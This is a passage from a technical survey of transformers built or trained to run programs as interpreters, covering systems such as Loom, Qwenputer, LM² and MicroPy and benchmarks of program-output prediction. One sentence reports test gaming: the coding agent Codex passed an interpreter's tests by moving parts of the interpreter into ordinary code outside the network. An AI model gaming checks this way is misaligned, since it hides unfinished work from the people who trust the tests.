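Writing the weights directly avoids this difficulty because each number can be stored as a quantity, and two hidden units are then enough to add any two numbers. Training was probably harder because the network had to learn a useful encoding of the numbers from examples in which few of the tokens were sums. The agent concluded that gradient descent, the usual training method, was the bottleneck, but a few attempts with one small network are weak evidence about training in general.

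The WASM Interpreter Transformer, by a developer who uses the name eastlondoner, is closer to Percepta's original because it runs WebAssembly. It passed all 112 of its test programs, but its loops can repeat at most 256 times. A program that applies one step of the Collatz rule per repetition would finish if it started from 27 but not from 6,171, which takes 261 steps. The test programs had to stay within this limit to pass, so the perfect score does not reflect it.

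### Loom: 22 operations in eight layers

*Loom* (Turkcan, April 2026) uses the earlier approach of Giannou and colleagues, in which the network receives the machine's entire state as a matrix and returns an updated one. One pass through Loom's eight layers executes one instruction. The harness feeds the updated matrix back in until the program counter reaches 0.

In the default version, the matrix has 155 rows and 1,024 columns. The first 32 columns are a scratchpad, the next 64 are memory cells, and the other 928 can each hold one instruction. Each memory cell holds an eight-bit integer, from −128 to 127, written as a column of −1s and 1s.

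An instruction consists of three column numbers, a, b and c. If a is 32 or more, the machine performs SUBLEQ, the single instruction of Giannou and colleagues' computer. Smaller values of a would point to the scratchpad, so Turkcan uses them as codes for 21 further operations. These include addition, bitwise logic, jumps, and reading or writing at an address the program has calculated.

Giannou and colleagues needed ten layers for one operation. Loom fits 22 operations into eight layers because it reduces them all to the same operation, subtraction. To add 5, it subtracts −5, and to copy a number, it subtracts 0. For a bitwise operation, the second layer computes the result in advance, and subtracting 0 leaves that result unchanged.

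If cell X holds 3 and cell Y holds 5, the instruction ADD X, Y goes as follows:

| Layer | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Attention finds the column that matches the program counter and copies its instruction |
| 2 | Attention reads the cells, and the feed-forward network sets up 3 and −5 |
| 3 | The feed-forward network rounds both numbers to exact −1s and 1s |
| 4 | The feed-forward network subtracts −5 from 3 |
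| 5 | Attention writes 8 to cell X |
| 6 | The feed-forward network adds 1 to the program counter and checks for a jump |
| 7 | The feed-forward network selects the next instruction |
| 8 | The feed-forward network rounds the memory and the program counter |

Loom computes all eight bits of a subtraction at once, whereas subtraction on paper goes column by column because each column may have to borrow from the next. For the bit worth P, Loom takes that bit and the bits below it from each number, and subtracts the second value from the first to get D. The bit of the answer is 1 if D lies between −P and −1 or between P and 2P − 1, and 0 otherwise. For example, to compute 3 − (−5), Loom uses the eight-bit code for −5, which is 11111011. For the bit worth 8, the two values are 3 and 11, so D is −8 and the bit is 1. All the other bits are 0, so the answer is 00001000, which is 8.

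Six ReLU units per bit are enough to test these intervals. Turkcan proved the rule correct and also checked it on all 65,536 pairs of eight-bit numbers. Percepta's announcement included no such proof for any of its instructions.

A compiler translates programs from a subset of C into Loom's instructions, and the network comes in three sizes:

| Matrix | Instructions | Memory cells | Example programs |
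|---|---|---|---|
| 146 × 512 | 320 | 160 | Sudoku solver (284 instructions) |
| 155 × 1,024 | 928 | 64 | Snake (210), simple 3D shooter (531) |
| 164 × 2,048 | 1,792 | 224 | Game of Life (570) |

The Sudoku solver fits into the smallest version because of one instruction, STORE, which writes to an address the program calculates. Without it, the compiler has to generate a separate case for every square of the grid. Each write then takes about 400 instructions instead of four, and the solver grows to 1,085 instructions.

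The largest version has only 224 bytes of memory for data. Each cell holds a signed eight-bit number, which cannot exceed 127, so 100 + 100 comes out as −56. The C subset has integers, conditions, loops and fixed-size arrays. The compiler must be able to paste each function's code into the place that calls it, so no function can call itself. Calculated addresses are also eight-bit numbers, so a program that needs more than 256 cells would require longer numbers, a wider matrix and new weights.

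Loom passed all 111 of its tests: 42 of single operations, 19 of operations that write to several places or interact, and 50 of compiled C programs with up to 1,000 steps. Its results were identical to those of an ordinary interpreter for the same instruction set. The FIND operation, which searches the memory for a value and returns its address, is known to fail if the value occurs twice. It then returns a mixture of both addresses, which is not a valid address. The compiler assumes that the value occurs only once and does not check.

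The project page for Turkcan's *Loom* has two versions of the game Doom. The transformer executes the game logic in one, but in the other, which uses the first level of the original game, an ordinary interpreter runs the enemies' behaviour. Turkcan also ran the network on a reconfigurable chip, but the reported test was a single instruction that increased a value from 5 to 6.

### A fixed matrix or a growing trace

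For a given matrix, every step in Loom takes the same amount of computation, however long the program has been running. Percepta's computation per step grows with the logarithm of the trace length if it uses the fast search, and in proportion to the trace length with standard attention. Loom also needs less storage. Its default matrix has 158,720 numbers, or about 635 kilobytes at 32 bits each. Percepta's transformer stores that much after about 315 tokens, or some 60 instructions, unless the harness deletes old entries.

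Loom takes a fixed but long time per instruction, about 10 milliseconds on a fast graphics card. A frame of Snake needs about 84 instructions, so it takes almost a second. A million instructions take 2 hours and 47 minutes, 60 times as long as Percepta's transformer needs at five tokens per instruction. Loom is slow partly because 99.9% of its weights are zero and the standard software still multiplies by the zeros.

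Overwriting also erases the record of the computation, so anyone who wants to inspect Loom's steps afterwards has to save the matrix after each pass. Like Giannou and colleagues' machine, Loom could not run inside a chatbot's ordinary decoding loop.

Turkcan presents using the same weights for every program as another difference from Percepta's system. This is misleading, because Percepta's general interpreter also does this.

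Attention is not what makes either machine general-purpose. The library *threshold-computers* contains processors made entirely of neurons that switch on when a weighted sum reaches a threshold. Such neurons can act as logic gates, so enough of them can make a processor. One of the library's processors runs C programs from an unmodified compiler. A smaller eight-bit one has passed a stricter test than Loom's, covering all 65,536 pairs of inputs for each of ten operations. The next systems are more unusual because they put a processor into a model that can also hold a conversation.

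### A processor inside Qwen

Qwenputer, by the AI engineer Divyansh Agrawal, is a version of the language model Qwen3.5-4B with a 32-bit RISC-V processor inside it. RISC-V is an open instruction set that real chips use and ordinary compilers support. According to the Tom's Hardware article *AI model gets a 32-bit RISC-V CPU compiled directly into its weights*, the processor consists of eleven layers in front of Qwen's own, and a compiler calculated all the weights in those eleven layers.

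The article's headline describes the model as using its own weights as RAM, but the weights do not change. Besides ordinary attention, Qwen3.5 has layers of a type called Gated DeltaNet. Such a layer keeps a table of fixed size and updates it with each token. Leaving aside the gate, which can make old values fade, the update to a selected row is

row ← row + β × (new value − row),

where β is the strength of the write. Suppose the row holds 3 and the new value is 8. With β at 0.5, the row becomes 5.5, and with β at 1 it becomes exactly 8. Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *LM²*, who build on Agrawal's compiler, use a strength of 1, keep the gate open and address a single row, so that each write replaces the old value. The table then works like RAM. A second write to the same address causes no tie, and the memory does not grow as the program runs.

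Agrawal reports that the processor passes the official RISC-V tests, gives the same results as the emulator QEMU, and has executed 18 million instructions without an error. If errors occurred at random, this would put the error rate below about one in six million instructions, with 95% confidence, but an error that only rare values trigger could still have gone unnoticed. The official tests are especially useful because other people wrote them to check processors of all kinds, though all these results come from the developer.

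The processor runs programs in C and in MicroPython, a small version of Python. MicroPython programs involve two interpreters, because the network executes RISC-V instructions that in turn interpret the user's Python. The processor also runs Doom, though very slowly. Agrawal added a file system for up to 512 files, which lasts beyond a conversation if the user saves the model's state. All this roughly doubles the size of the model, to almost 19 gigabytes.

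### The price of generality

QwenPU adds a vector unit, which works on several numbers at once, to Agrawal's processor. It can run stories260K, a language model with only 260,000 weights that writes children's stories, as an ordinary C program. Qwen, the host model, generates about 53,000 tokens for each token of the story, or about 25,000 per character. Most of these tokens only move the processor forward. At 100 host tokens a second, each character would take more than four minutes.

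To avoid this overhead, Chawla and Dhiman dropped the processor in November 2026. Their system, LM², turns a trained story model directly into added layers, which compute the next character in a single forward pass.

An ordinary story model would not survive this intact, because Qwen calculates in a 16-bit format that is exact only for whole numbers from −256 to 256. For example, 257 becomes 256. Chawla and Dhiman therefore trained a new model, G1, whose hidden neurons are either on or off. A neuron switches on if the sum z of its inputs reaches a threshold θ, which two ReLU units can compute:

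ReLU(z − θ + 1) − ReLU(z − θ).

With a threshold of 10, a sum of 9 gives 0 − 0 = 0, and a sum of 14 gives 5 − 4 = 1. To keep these numbers within the exact range, each neuron in G1's first hidden layer adds up only 24 whole numbers between −7 and 7. Each neuron in the other two hidden layers has at most 500 connections, with weights of −1 or 1. One feed-forward network in the host can then compute an entire hidden layer of G1. The model reads the last 16 characters of the story, and eight lookup tables supply the character that followed the same few letters the last time they appeared.

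| | QwenPU | LM², smaller host | LM², larger host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host model | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Qwen3.5-4B |
| Host tokens per character | about 25,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Size | 26.7 GB | 18.1 GB | about 56 GB |
| Bits per character | 0.894 | 1.145 | 1.132 |
| What it can run | any program that fits its memory | one story model | one story model |

LM² needs far fewer host tokens because the processor works through the story model only a few operations at a time. Chawla and Dhiman estimate that one host token covers about six of the operations that stories260K performs with its weights. In LM², one host token covers about 1.26 million operations of G1. A pass takes a different amount of time in each system and the story models differ too, so the ratio of 25,000 to 1 is not a speed-up.

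With the same host, the processor QwenPU is less than half the size of LM², probably because a processor reuses the same circuits for every operation, while LM² needs separate connections for every weight of the story model.

LM² also predicts text less well. On average, G1 gives the character that actually comes next about 16% less probability than stories260K does, although G1 has about 22 times as many weights. The gap between G1 and the model QwenPU runs may be smaller, because QwenPU uses a version of stories260K with less precise weights than the original tested by Chawla and Dhiman. They did not determine which of G1's restrictions worsens its predictions most.

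A QwenPU user only has to load another program to switch to a better story model. An LM² user would have to train a new model under the same restrictions, which took 73 minutes for G1, and then compile it. In this respect, LM² is like the adders and the Breakout player, whose weights each contain one algorithm.

The systems compare as follows:

| System | Instruction set | Where the state is | What the harness does | Main limits | Reported tests |
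|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austegard's rebuild | 12 stack instructions, later 55 | Growing trace | Runs the loop, perhaps some arithmetic | First version reaches only three numbers | All traces correct in the first version |
| WASM Interpreter Transformer | WebAssembly | Growing trace | Runs the loop | 256 repetitions per loop | 112 of 112 programs |
| Loom | 22 operations | Fixed matrix | Feeds the matrix back | Eight-bit numbers, at most 224 memory cells | 111 of 111 tests, subtraction on all pairs |
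| Qwenputer | 32-bit RISC-V | DeltaNet tables | Runs the loop, can save the state | Slow, almost 19 GB | Official RISC-V tests, 18 million instructions |
| QwenPU | RISC-V with a vector unit | As in Qwenputer | Runs the loop | About 25,000 host tokens per character | Runs stories260K |
| LM² | None, one story model | DeltaNet tables | Runs the loop and the routing | One task, weaker text | 300-character runs match the reference |

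### What the language model gains

In LM², a harness outside the model uses Qwen to help decide when to call the circuit. The harness prompts Qwen to answer whether the user wants a story and compares the scores for "yes" and "no". If "yes" scores higher, the harness has Qwen start a tool call and write the first sentence, and the circuit continues from there. The smaller Qwen model classified 56 of 60 messages correctly and wrongly sent the other four to the story circuit, including requests for a haiku and for the history of the Eiffel Tower. The larger model classified all 60 correctly.

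The circuit and the host share no learned weights. While the circuit writes, a flag cancels the effect of Qwen's own layers, so Qwen adds nothing to the story after the first sentence. In one demonstration, Qwen introduced a little dog named Barnaby, and the circuit continued, "He wanted to find a new toy in his mouth". The harness can skip Qwen's layers during this part without changing the text, which raises the speed to between 85 and 90 characters a second, compared with about 7 for an earlier version that used all the layers.

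Keeping the two parts separate protects the host. On ordinary text, 15 of 16 test continuations from the smaller model were identical before and after the merger. But because of the separation, Qwen becomes no better at writing stories itself, just as the agent-written multiplication modules left the rest of their host's arithmetic unchanged. Agrawal stresses that in Qwenputer the model can use its processor without any outside tool, but Qwen still sends instructions to the processor and reads the results back, much as it would with an external interpreter.

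The practical gain is that one file contains everything, so nobody has to run a second service. Chawla and Dhiman acknowledge that a separate small model can also run on the user's computer and may need fewer resources. At one byte per weight, G1 would take less than six megabytes. Qwen3.5-0.8B takes about 1.6 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, while the merged model takes 18.1 gigabytes. Much of the increase comes from widening the residual stream from 1,024 numbers to 5,632 to make room for the circuit, which requires padding Qwen's matrices with zeros.

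Neither Agrawal nor Chawla and Dhiman trained the host together with the circuit, so the circuit remains a built-in tool.

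## Interpreters learned by training

People, compilers and coding agents calculated the weights of nearly every computer described so far. Ordinary training may not find such weights. Austegard's agent tried to find them this way and failed. But two other projects have trained small transformers to run programs that were not in their training data, by training them on single steps of execution instead of whole programs.

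### From answers to steps

Early work trained networks only on the programs' final output. *Learning to Execute* (2014), by Wojciech Zaremba and Ilya Sutskever, trained a recurrent network to read short programs character by character and predict what they print. Although the programs were simple enough to evaluate in a single pass from left to right, accuracy fell as the numbers got longer and the nesting got deeper.

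Scott Reed and Nando de Freitas trained their neural programmer-interpreter (2016) on execution traces, which record the intermediate steps of a procedure. It could call simple procedures to carry out larger ones. Although it was called an interpreter, users could not give it a new program to run. It learned only specific functions that its designers had chosen, as Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*.

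In 2021, Maxwell Nye and colleagues trained language models to write out intermediate results in an execution trace, which they called a "scratchpad". According to *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026), tracing a program this way worked better than predicting its output directly. But in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) cite studies of algorithms, logic and planning in which accuracy drops sharply as the written reasoning gets longer.

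### A one-instruction computer found by training

A network that has learned to execute one step correctly from every possible state of a machine can run any program that fits in the machine's memory. The training examples can therefore be random states, and nobody has to write meaningful programs.

Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a co-author of Giannou's paper on a hand-built SUBLEQ computer, tried training a network to execute the same single instruction and describes the result in the blog post *Can You Train a Computer?* His machine has 32 memory cells, each holding a number from −128 to 127. The network receives 33 tokens, one for each cell and one for the program counter, and returns the 33 tokens of the next state, which a loop feeds back in. Program and data share the 32 cells, so a program of eight instructions, at three cells each, leaves eight cells for data.

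The trained transformer has six layers and 4.9 million weights. It made no mistakes on about 3,700 states not seen in training, and it got more than 99.5% of about 800 program runs right. The programs included multiplication, division, square roots and Fibonacci numbers. The longest correct run computed the square root of 100 in 61 steps. Training included single steps from multiplication runs, but no complete run of any program. Memorization cannot explain these results, since the 32 cells have about 10⁷⁷ possible states.

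It took several attempts to train a working interpreter. One of Papailiopoulos's students had given up after a couple of weeks, and two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, also failed at first. Codex then passed the tests by moving parts of the interpreter into ordinary code around the network. Papailiopoulos thinks the most important change was reducing the number of possible tokens from about 65,000 to 256.

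One step of SUBLEQ alters at most two of the 33 tokens, a memory cell and the program counter, so a network that copies its input gets 94% of the tokens right without executing anything. Claude Code also weighted errors on the changed tokens 100 times as heavily as errors on the others, and the network then learned the instruction. Almost all its remaining errors were in cells that should have stayed the same.

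The results show that training can find an interpreter for a complete, though tiny, machine. But an accuracy of 99.5% would be terrible for a processor, and 32 bytes is very little memory. The results also rest on Papailiopoulos's own account of an experiment he calls messy.

### MicroPy and PENCIL

Xu and colleagues designed a richer language, MicroPy, and trained a transformer to interpret it. A MicroPy program consists of procedure definitions and an expression to evaluate. Procedures can call themselves, which lets a program repeat steps. Besides procedure calls and variables, the language has only seven operations. They choose between two expressions, test whether two objects are equal, check whether an object has an attribute, read an attribute, set an attribute, evaluate two expressions in order, and try an expression but undo its effects if it fails.

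MicroPy has no built-in numbers. A program represents 5 as a chain of three objects, one for each bit, and adds two numbers by stepping through both chains and keeping track of the carry. The prompt contains the addition procedure, so addition is not built into the weights.

Each step either retrieves something from the context, such as the value of a variable, or rewrites an expression into a simpler one. Thousands of steps would soon fill the context, so Xu and colleagues use PENCIL, a method for erasing finished work. The model writes one marker when it starts a subtask and another when it has the result. The harness then deletes the working in between and keeps the result. For example, suppose a program evaluates "not (true and false)", with *not* and *and* defined as procedures:

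| What the model does | What remains in the context |
|---|---|
| Starts a subtask for the part in parentheses | not(…) and the subtask and(true, false) |
| Replaces *and* by its definition | not(…) and "if true then false, else false" |
| Evaluates the condition | not(false) |
| Replaces *not* by its definition | "if false then false, else true" |
| Evaluates the condition | true |

This leaves out many small steps that look up definitions and variables. Because the harness removes finished subtasks, the context grows with the memory a program is using instead of with its running time. The harness follows the same deletion rule for every program and never chooses the next step, so the interpreting still happens in the weights.

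Two generators supplied the training data. One produced random programs with traces of at most 128 steps. Random programs seldom reach unusual situations, such as a condition nested inside several procedure calls, so the other generator started from a chosen situation, produced a program that led to it, and kept only the step where it occurred. The transformer has ten layers and 59.5 million weights, and it trained on about 500 billion tokens in roughly a week on eight graphics cards.

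Xu and colleagues then tested it on programs that people had written:

| Task | Programs | Total steps | Longest run, in steps | Longest input, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy bits | 9 | 2,250 | 422 | 725 |
| Flip bits | 9 | 3,060 | 572 | 774 |
| Add | 9 | 12,753 | 2,365 | 1,514 |
| Multiply | 9 | 24,379 | 7,552 | 2,197 |
| Check a solution to a logic puzzle | 36 | 10,015 | 628 | 1,398 |
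| Solve a logic puzzle | 180 | 172,251 | 5,020 | 2,091 |

In the logic puzzles, known as SAT problems, the program looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of conditions. The puzzles here have two to four variables, so there are at most 16 combinations to try.

The transformer predicted every token of all 224,708 steps correctly. Xu and colleagues scored individual steps, not completed runs. That difference would matter a great deal at 99.9% accuracy but doesn't matter with a perfect score, because a run that starts correctly also ends correctly if every correct state leads to the correct next state.

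The trained interpreter is slow. Adding two-bit numbers takes 469 steps, and each further bit seems to add 237, so 3 + 5 would take about 700 steps. Percepta's transformer uses 17 tokens for the same sum.

### How new were the test programs?

The longest test run has 59 times as many steps as the longest training program, but no test input exceeded 2,197 tokens, and training used sequences of up to 4,096. PENCIL lets the transformer treat each step as a separate short problem. This is a sensible way to build an interpreter, since a processor also does a fixed amount of work per cycle. But the tests don't show whether the transformer generalizes to inputs longer than those in training, and a program whose unfinished work exceeds 4,096 tokens cannot run.

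The human-written programs differ only moderately from the random ones in their mix of operations. They use more conditions, variable lookups and procedure calls, but every type of operation in them also occurs in the training data. Xu and colleagues designed the generator to cover every combination of operations that the language allows, within its size limits.

Two failures of a model trained on less varied data show how much accuracy depends on what the training data covers. In the first program, the model had to copy a list of 52 assignments. It copied 107 tokens correctly, wrote the name of the wrong object, and then copied the rest correctly. The result still looked well formed. The second program called a procedure without arguments, which never happened in training. The model made seven errors in 3,544 steps, enough to make the run fail.

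Xu and colleagues added both situations to the generator, and the final model handles them correctly. They had anticipated these gaps because they designed the language. A programmer who knows nothing about the generator might write something they did not anticipate, so testing the model on programs by such people would be more informative than more runs of the same six tasks.

The 252 test programs are only six programs, in the usual sense of the word, and their helper procedures, run on different data. The 224,708 steps are not a random sample of everything the interpreter might have to do, because a multiplication repeats similar steps hundreds of times. Even if they were, a perfect score would only put the error rate below about one in 75,000, with 95% confidence. A network with that error rate would complete the longest test run nine times out of ten, but would almost never get through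 a million steps.

Memory is also limited. The tested version of MicroPy cannot create new objects, so the prompt has to supply every object a program will use. The objects' names come from a fixed list of tokens, so a larger memory would require new tokens, and the model would need training to use them.

"Universal" therefore fairly describes the language, given enough objects, but not yet the trained network. The experiment shows that ordinary training can find a working interpreter for a small language, at least for the six algorithms tested. It used one language and one training run, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish correctness at arbitrary length.

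### Parity, or why training finds the wrong algorithm

Xu and colleagues showed the network exactly what to do at each step. A network trained only on questions and answers may fail to learn an algorithm that it is able to represent. With *ALTA*, researchers can study this gap by compiling an algorithm into a transformer and then training a similar transformer on examples of the same task.

Parity is the standard example. The task is to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. A person can do this with a single bit of memory, by going through the string and flipping the bit at every 1. An ALTA program does the same in a transformer that repeats one layer. In each layer, the next position takes the result from its left-hand neighbour and flips it if its own digit is 1. For the string 1, 0, 1, the results are:

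| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After the first layer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After the second layer | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last position now holds 0, because the number of ones is even. A string of n digits takes n − 1 layers.

The transformer can also find the left-hand neighbour by its position number instead of looking one place to the left. Or it can count all the ones in a single layer and look up in a table whether the count is odd. All three programs are correct when compiled, but they differ in what a transformer can learn of them from a training set.

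Suppose the training strings have at most 20 digits. The researchers remove from each program everything that these examples do not require, and check what the remaining "minimal" program does with strings of 21 to 40 digits:

| Program | What the examples leave out | Longer strings |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour by position number | Positions above 20 | Fails |
| Neighbour one place to the left | Nothing | Correct at every length |
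| Count and look up | Table entries for more than 20 ones | Correct only with up to 20 ones |

The counting program can therefore handle a string of 40 digits with 15 ones, but not one of 25 digits with 21 ones. Transformers trained to reproduce each program's intermediate steps succeeded and failed in the same cases as the program's minimal version.

The researchers also trained several kinds of transformer on strings and answers only. Some repeated the same layer enough times to run the step-by-step algorithm on every training string. Yet all of them behaved like the counting program and failed on strings with more ones than any training string had. They had learned a shortcut, a method that works on the training examples in fewer sequential steps but fails on larger ones.

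Training produced the counting shortcut even though the minimal counting program needs 31 rules and the step-by-step program only 7. The counting program needs fewer layers, however, and the researchers saw the same preference for fewer layers in SCAN, a test in which a model translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Their compiled program solves every SCAN example but uses up to 512 layers. Trained transformers with up to 256 layers in each of their two halves generalized poorly, and adding layers did not help.

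*ALTA* also includes a compiled interpreter for SUBLEQ. A correct interpreter must carry out steps in order, however many there are, but training on final answers seems to favour methods that avoid this. That may explain why both successful attempts to train an interpreter used single steps.

### Which algorithms work on longer inputs

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) proposed that, as a rule of thumb, transformers are likely to learn an algorithm that works on inputs longer than those in training if a short program in RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP, can express it. The format of the task therefore matters. Rewriting parity and addition so that each step was simple in RASP-L let transformers trained from scratch handle much longer inputs.

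Later work replaced the rule of thumb with theorems about C-RASP, a related language whose programs count the earlier positions that meet some condition and compare the counts. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves that an idealized form of training generalizes to longer inputs on every problem that C-RASP can express. C-RASP cannot express parity. Experiments agree closely with the theory. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) gives a procedure that decides whether C-RASP can express a given regular language, a pattern that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize. In its tests, transformers generalized well on the patterns that C-RASP can express, but their accuracy on the others fell sharply beyond the training length.

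C-RASP also cannot express flip-flop, a problem especially relevant to interpreters. The input contains a series of writes to one memory cell, and the model must report the latest value. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) connects this limitation to the persistent glitches that earlier researchers observed in transformers trained on the task. Percepta's machine, like any interpreter with a growing trace, has to solve the same problem. Compiled weights can include a rule for finding the latest entry, but training tends to find a rule that eventually fails.

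Kraus and colleagues prove that, with a fixed set of tokens and standard position encodings, a transformer whose written steps follow a C-RASP program can solve only problems in TC⁰, the same limit as for a single forward pass. According to this result, training cannot be relied on to find weights that use written steps to run arbitrary programs at every length.

They also found a way around the barrier. They number the memory cells with special tokens called signposts, and the trace records the old value as well as the new one at each change. Suppose a cell starts at 3, changes to 8, back to 3 and then to 5. The trace contains "3 to 8", "8 to 3" and "3 to 5". The cell has changed to 8 once and from 8 once, so 8 cancels out. It has changed from 3 twice but to 3 only once, so it no longer holds its starting value. It has changed to 5 once and never from 5, so it now holds 5. The model can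 find the current value by counting these changes, without finding the latest entry.

With this format, the idealized training procedure can learn to imitate any Turing machine, provided that the supply of signposts grows with the problem. The gains were more modest in practice, when Kraus and colleagues trained transformers with 25 million weights on problems up to length 30. When the trace recorded changes, the models could solve parity problems up to length 60, where they failed with an ordinary trace. With signposts, they could track five objects in problems up to 1.7 times the training length, and recording changes as well improved the result further. These figures come from the three training runs that did best on a validation set.

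The theory also doesn't establish how much training is enough. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) points out that earlier theorems gave no limit on the number or length of the examples needed. In some cases the theory predicts success only after an astronomically large number of examples.

These findings are consistent with the MicroPy result. The theorem by Kraus and colleagues concerns traces that keep growing, whereas PENCIL keeps every input within the length used in training. But the findings suggest that raising MicroPy's memory limit will take more than a larger context window, because the model would again have to find the latest value among more entries than there were in its training data.

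### Building the operations into the network

Researchers can build operations such as addition and branching into the network instead of leaving training to discover them. *Emergent Discrete Controller Modules for Symbolic Planning in Transformers* (Rafiuddin and Khan, 2026) adds a small controller to every second layer of a 12-layer transformer. The controller has eight registers, and in each of those layers it can assign a value, add, compare, branch or do nothing. Early in training it applies a blend of these operations, so that error signals can reach all of them. The blend gradually narrows until the controller applies only one.

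They trained the network on lists and graphs with up to 80 items and tested it on 320:

| Task | Ordinary transformer | With controller |
|---|---|---|
| Sort a list | 38.7% | 91.6% |
| Add up a list | 41.2% | 93.8% |
| Visit the nodes of a graph in order of distance | 57.9% | 83.5% |

The controller clearly matters for sorting, because switching it off in the trained network lowered accuracy from 91.6% to 44.8%.

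The figures for adding up a list are puzzling. The numbers range from 0 to 999, so 320 of them typically total about 160,000, while a list of 80 cannot exceed 79,920. Rafiuddin and Khan describe the sum as a single token, with a separate token for each integer. Nearly every correct answer at length 320 would then be a token that was never correct in training, and it is hard to see how the network could have learned when to choose it. The description may omit part of the output format. Sorting does not have this problem, since its outputs stay between 0 and 999.

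Rafiuddin and Khan also prove that such a network can run any program whose steps and loop repetitions are limited. But the required depth grows with those limits, and the tested network can perform only six controller operations per forward pass. That network takes a list or a graph as input rather than a program, so it is not an interpreter.

### Training on real programs

Real programming languages are much larger than MicroPy, and training a model on them takes far more data. *CWM* (2025) describes Code World Model, a language model with 32 billion weights that Meta's FAIR CodeGen team released in September 2025. The model was trained on many Python execution traces. It can still write code and answer questions, but it can also act as an interpreter by predicting which line Python executes next and each variable's value afterwards. For a program with the lines `x = 3` and `y = x + 5`,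 the trace lists the first line with x at 3, then the second line with x still at 3 and y at 8.

*Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026) tested it on two standard collections of short Python programs. It predicted the right output for 85.0% of the programs in one and 91.4% in the other. A few predictions failed because the trace exceeded the limit of 8,000 tokens. Among the other failures, the most common problem was text. In the first collection, strings of text made up 46% of the outputs but 73% of the wrong answers.

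Rahmani tested this by nesting simple functions inside one another. On data other than strings, such as numbers and lists, the model got all 70 programs right at a depth of five. On strings, it got 75% right at a depth of two and 25% at a depth of five. The individual string functions worked 95.3% of the time on average, so if errors were independent, about 79% of the string programs at depth five should have succeeded.

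He attributes the difference to tokenization. The text "-." is a single token on its own, but in "a-.-.b" the same characters are grouped into different tokens. A model asked to split the longer text at every "-." may therefore fail to find it. Each function in a nested program can change the grouping again. Percepta's transformer and MicroPy avoid this by giving every byte or name its own token.

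Rahmani found a different weakness with longer programs in which every line rearranges the values of the same five variables. The model's accuracy collapsed beyond 64 lines, usually because it wrote the wrong next line of the program, which made all the later values wrong. When he supplied the correct line at each step, the model got the final values right in 90% of 128-line programs, which corresponds to about one error in 1,200 steps.

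Rahmani concludes that the model can keep track of values over long runs if it has the correct commands. This is good evidence that it has learned what the lines do. But an interpreter must also find the next instruction, and in the successful test the harness did that. These programs contain no jumps, so the next instruction is always the next line of the prompt.

Repeated lines may be the cause. Five values can be rearranged in only 120 ways, so a program of 128 such lines must contain duplicates. A model that finds its place by searching for the line it just executed may continue from the wrong copy. Kraus and colleagues identify copying text with repetitions as one of the two main obstacles to longer traces, and their signposts are meant to remove it. Numbering every line would be a simple way to test whether the same remedy works for Code World Model.

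## How reliably released language models execute programs

Code World Model was specially trained to predict how Python programs run, but the claim about released models also covers ordinary language models. The claim excludes tools, so the results below come from models working without them, except in one passage on tool-using agents.

### Predicting what a program prints

In the usual test, a model gets a program and an input and must give the output. CRUXEval (2024) uses 800 generated Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, and CRUXEval-X extended it to 19 programming languages. *DuET* (2026) contrasts such tests with a similar-looking task, test output prediction, in which the model sees a description of the problem but no code. A good score on that task shows that a model can work out what a program should do, which is a different skill from executing one.

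Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, tested 2026 models on a harder version of the task. They made 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them solutions to programming contest problems. Each case has four questions. In two, the model must give the program's output, once for an input that leads to a short run and once for an input that leads to a longer one. In the other two, it must give the values of certain variables during the longer run, once at a point inside a loop and once right after the loop ends.

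Some models answered with reasoning on, which means that they wrote out working before the answer, and again with reasoning off or at its minimum:

| Model | Output, short run | Output, long run | Variables inside the loop | Variables after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning on | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning on | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
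| GLM-5.3, reasoning on | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning on | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2% | 32.5% | 7.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning off | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Reasoning makes the largest difference, as the limits of a single forward pass would suggest.

The best score on long runs was 77%, which is impressive for a system not built as an interpreter but far too low for a real one. The test did not include GPT-6 Astra, which may do better. Performance depends heavily on the kind of program. Chen and colleagues used a single routine from NetworkX, a popular Python library for working with networks, for 30 of the cases. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 6 of the 120 questions about this routine correctly, and no other model answered any correctly.

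Longer runs go wrong more often. Across all the models and settings, switching to the longer-running input of the same Python program turned 528 correct answers into wrong ones and only 147 wrong answers into correct ones. But the longer-running inputs may also involve larger numbers, different branches and longer outputs, so the number of steps may not be the only cause.

GPT-5.6 Sol answered questions about the final output correctly more often than questions about variables inside the loop. This is odd, because a model that simulated the program step by step would reach those variables before the final output, so they should be easier. Part of the gap may come from having to report several values at once. Models may also sometimes find the output without simulating the run.

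### A thousand steps without taking them

One case shows how this could happen. The program reads a string of zeros and ones and adds a number to a running total at each character. The long input is "01" repeated 501 times, so the loop runs 1,002 times, and the final total is 251,502.

The first eight characters add 0, 2, 2, 2, 4, 2, 6 and 2. Every second character adds 2, and the characters in between add 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, up to 1,000. The regular 2s add up to 1,002 and the growing numbers to 250,500, for a total of 251,502. A model that detects the pattern can stop simulating after about ten characters and calculate the rest. The same pattern gives the total halfway through.

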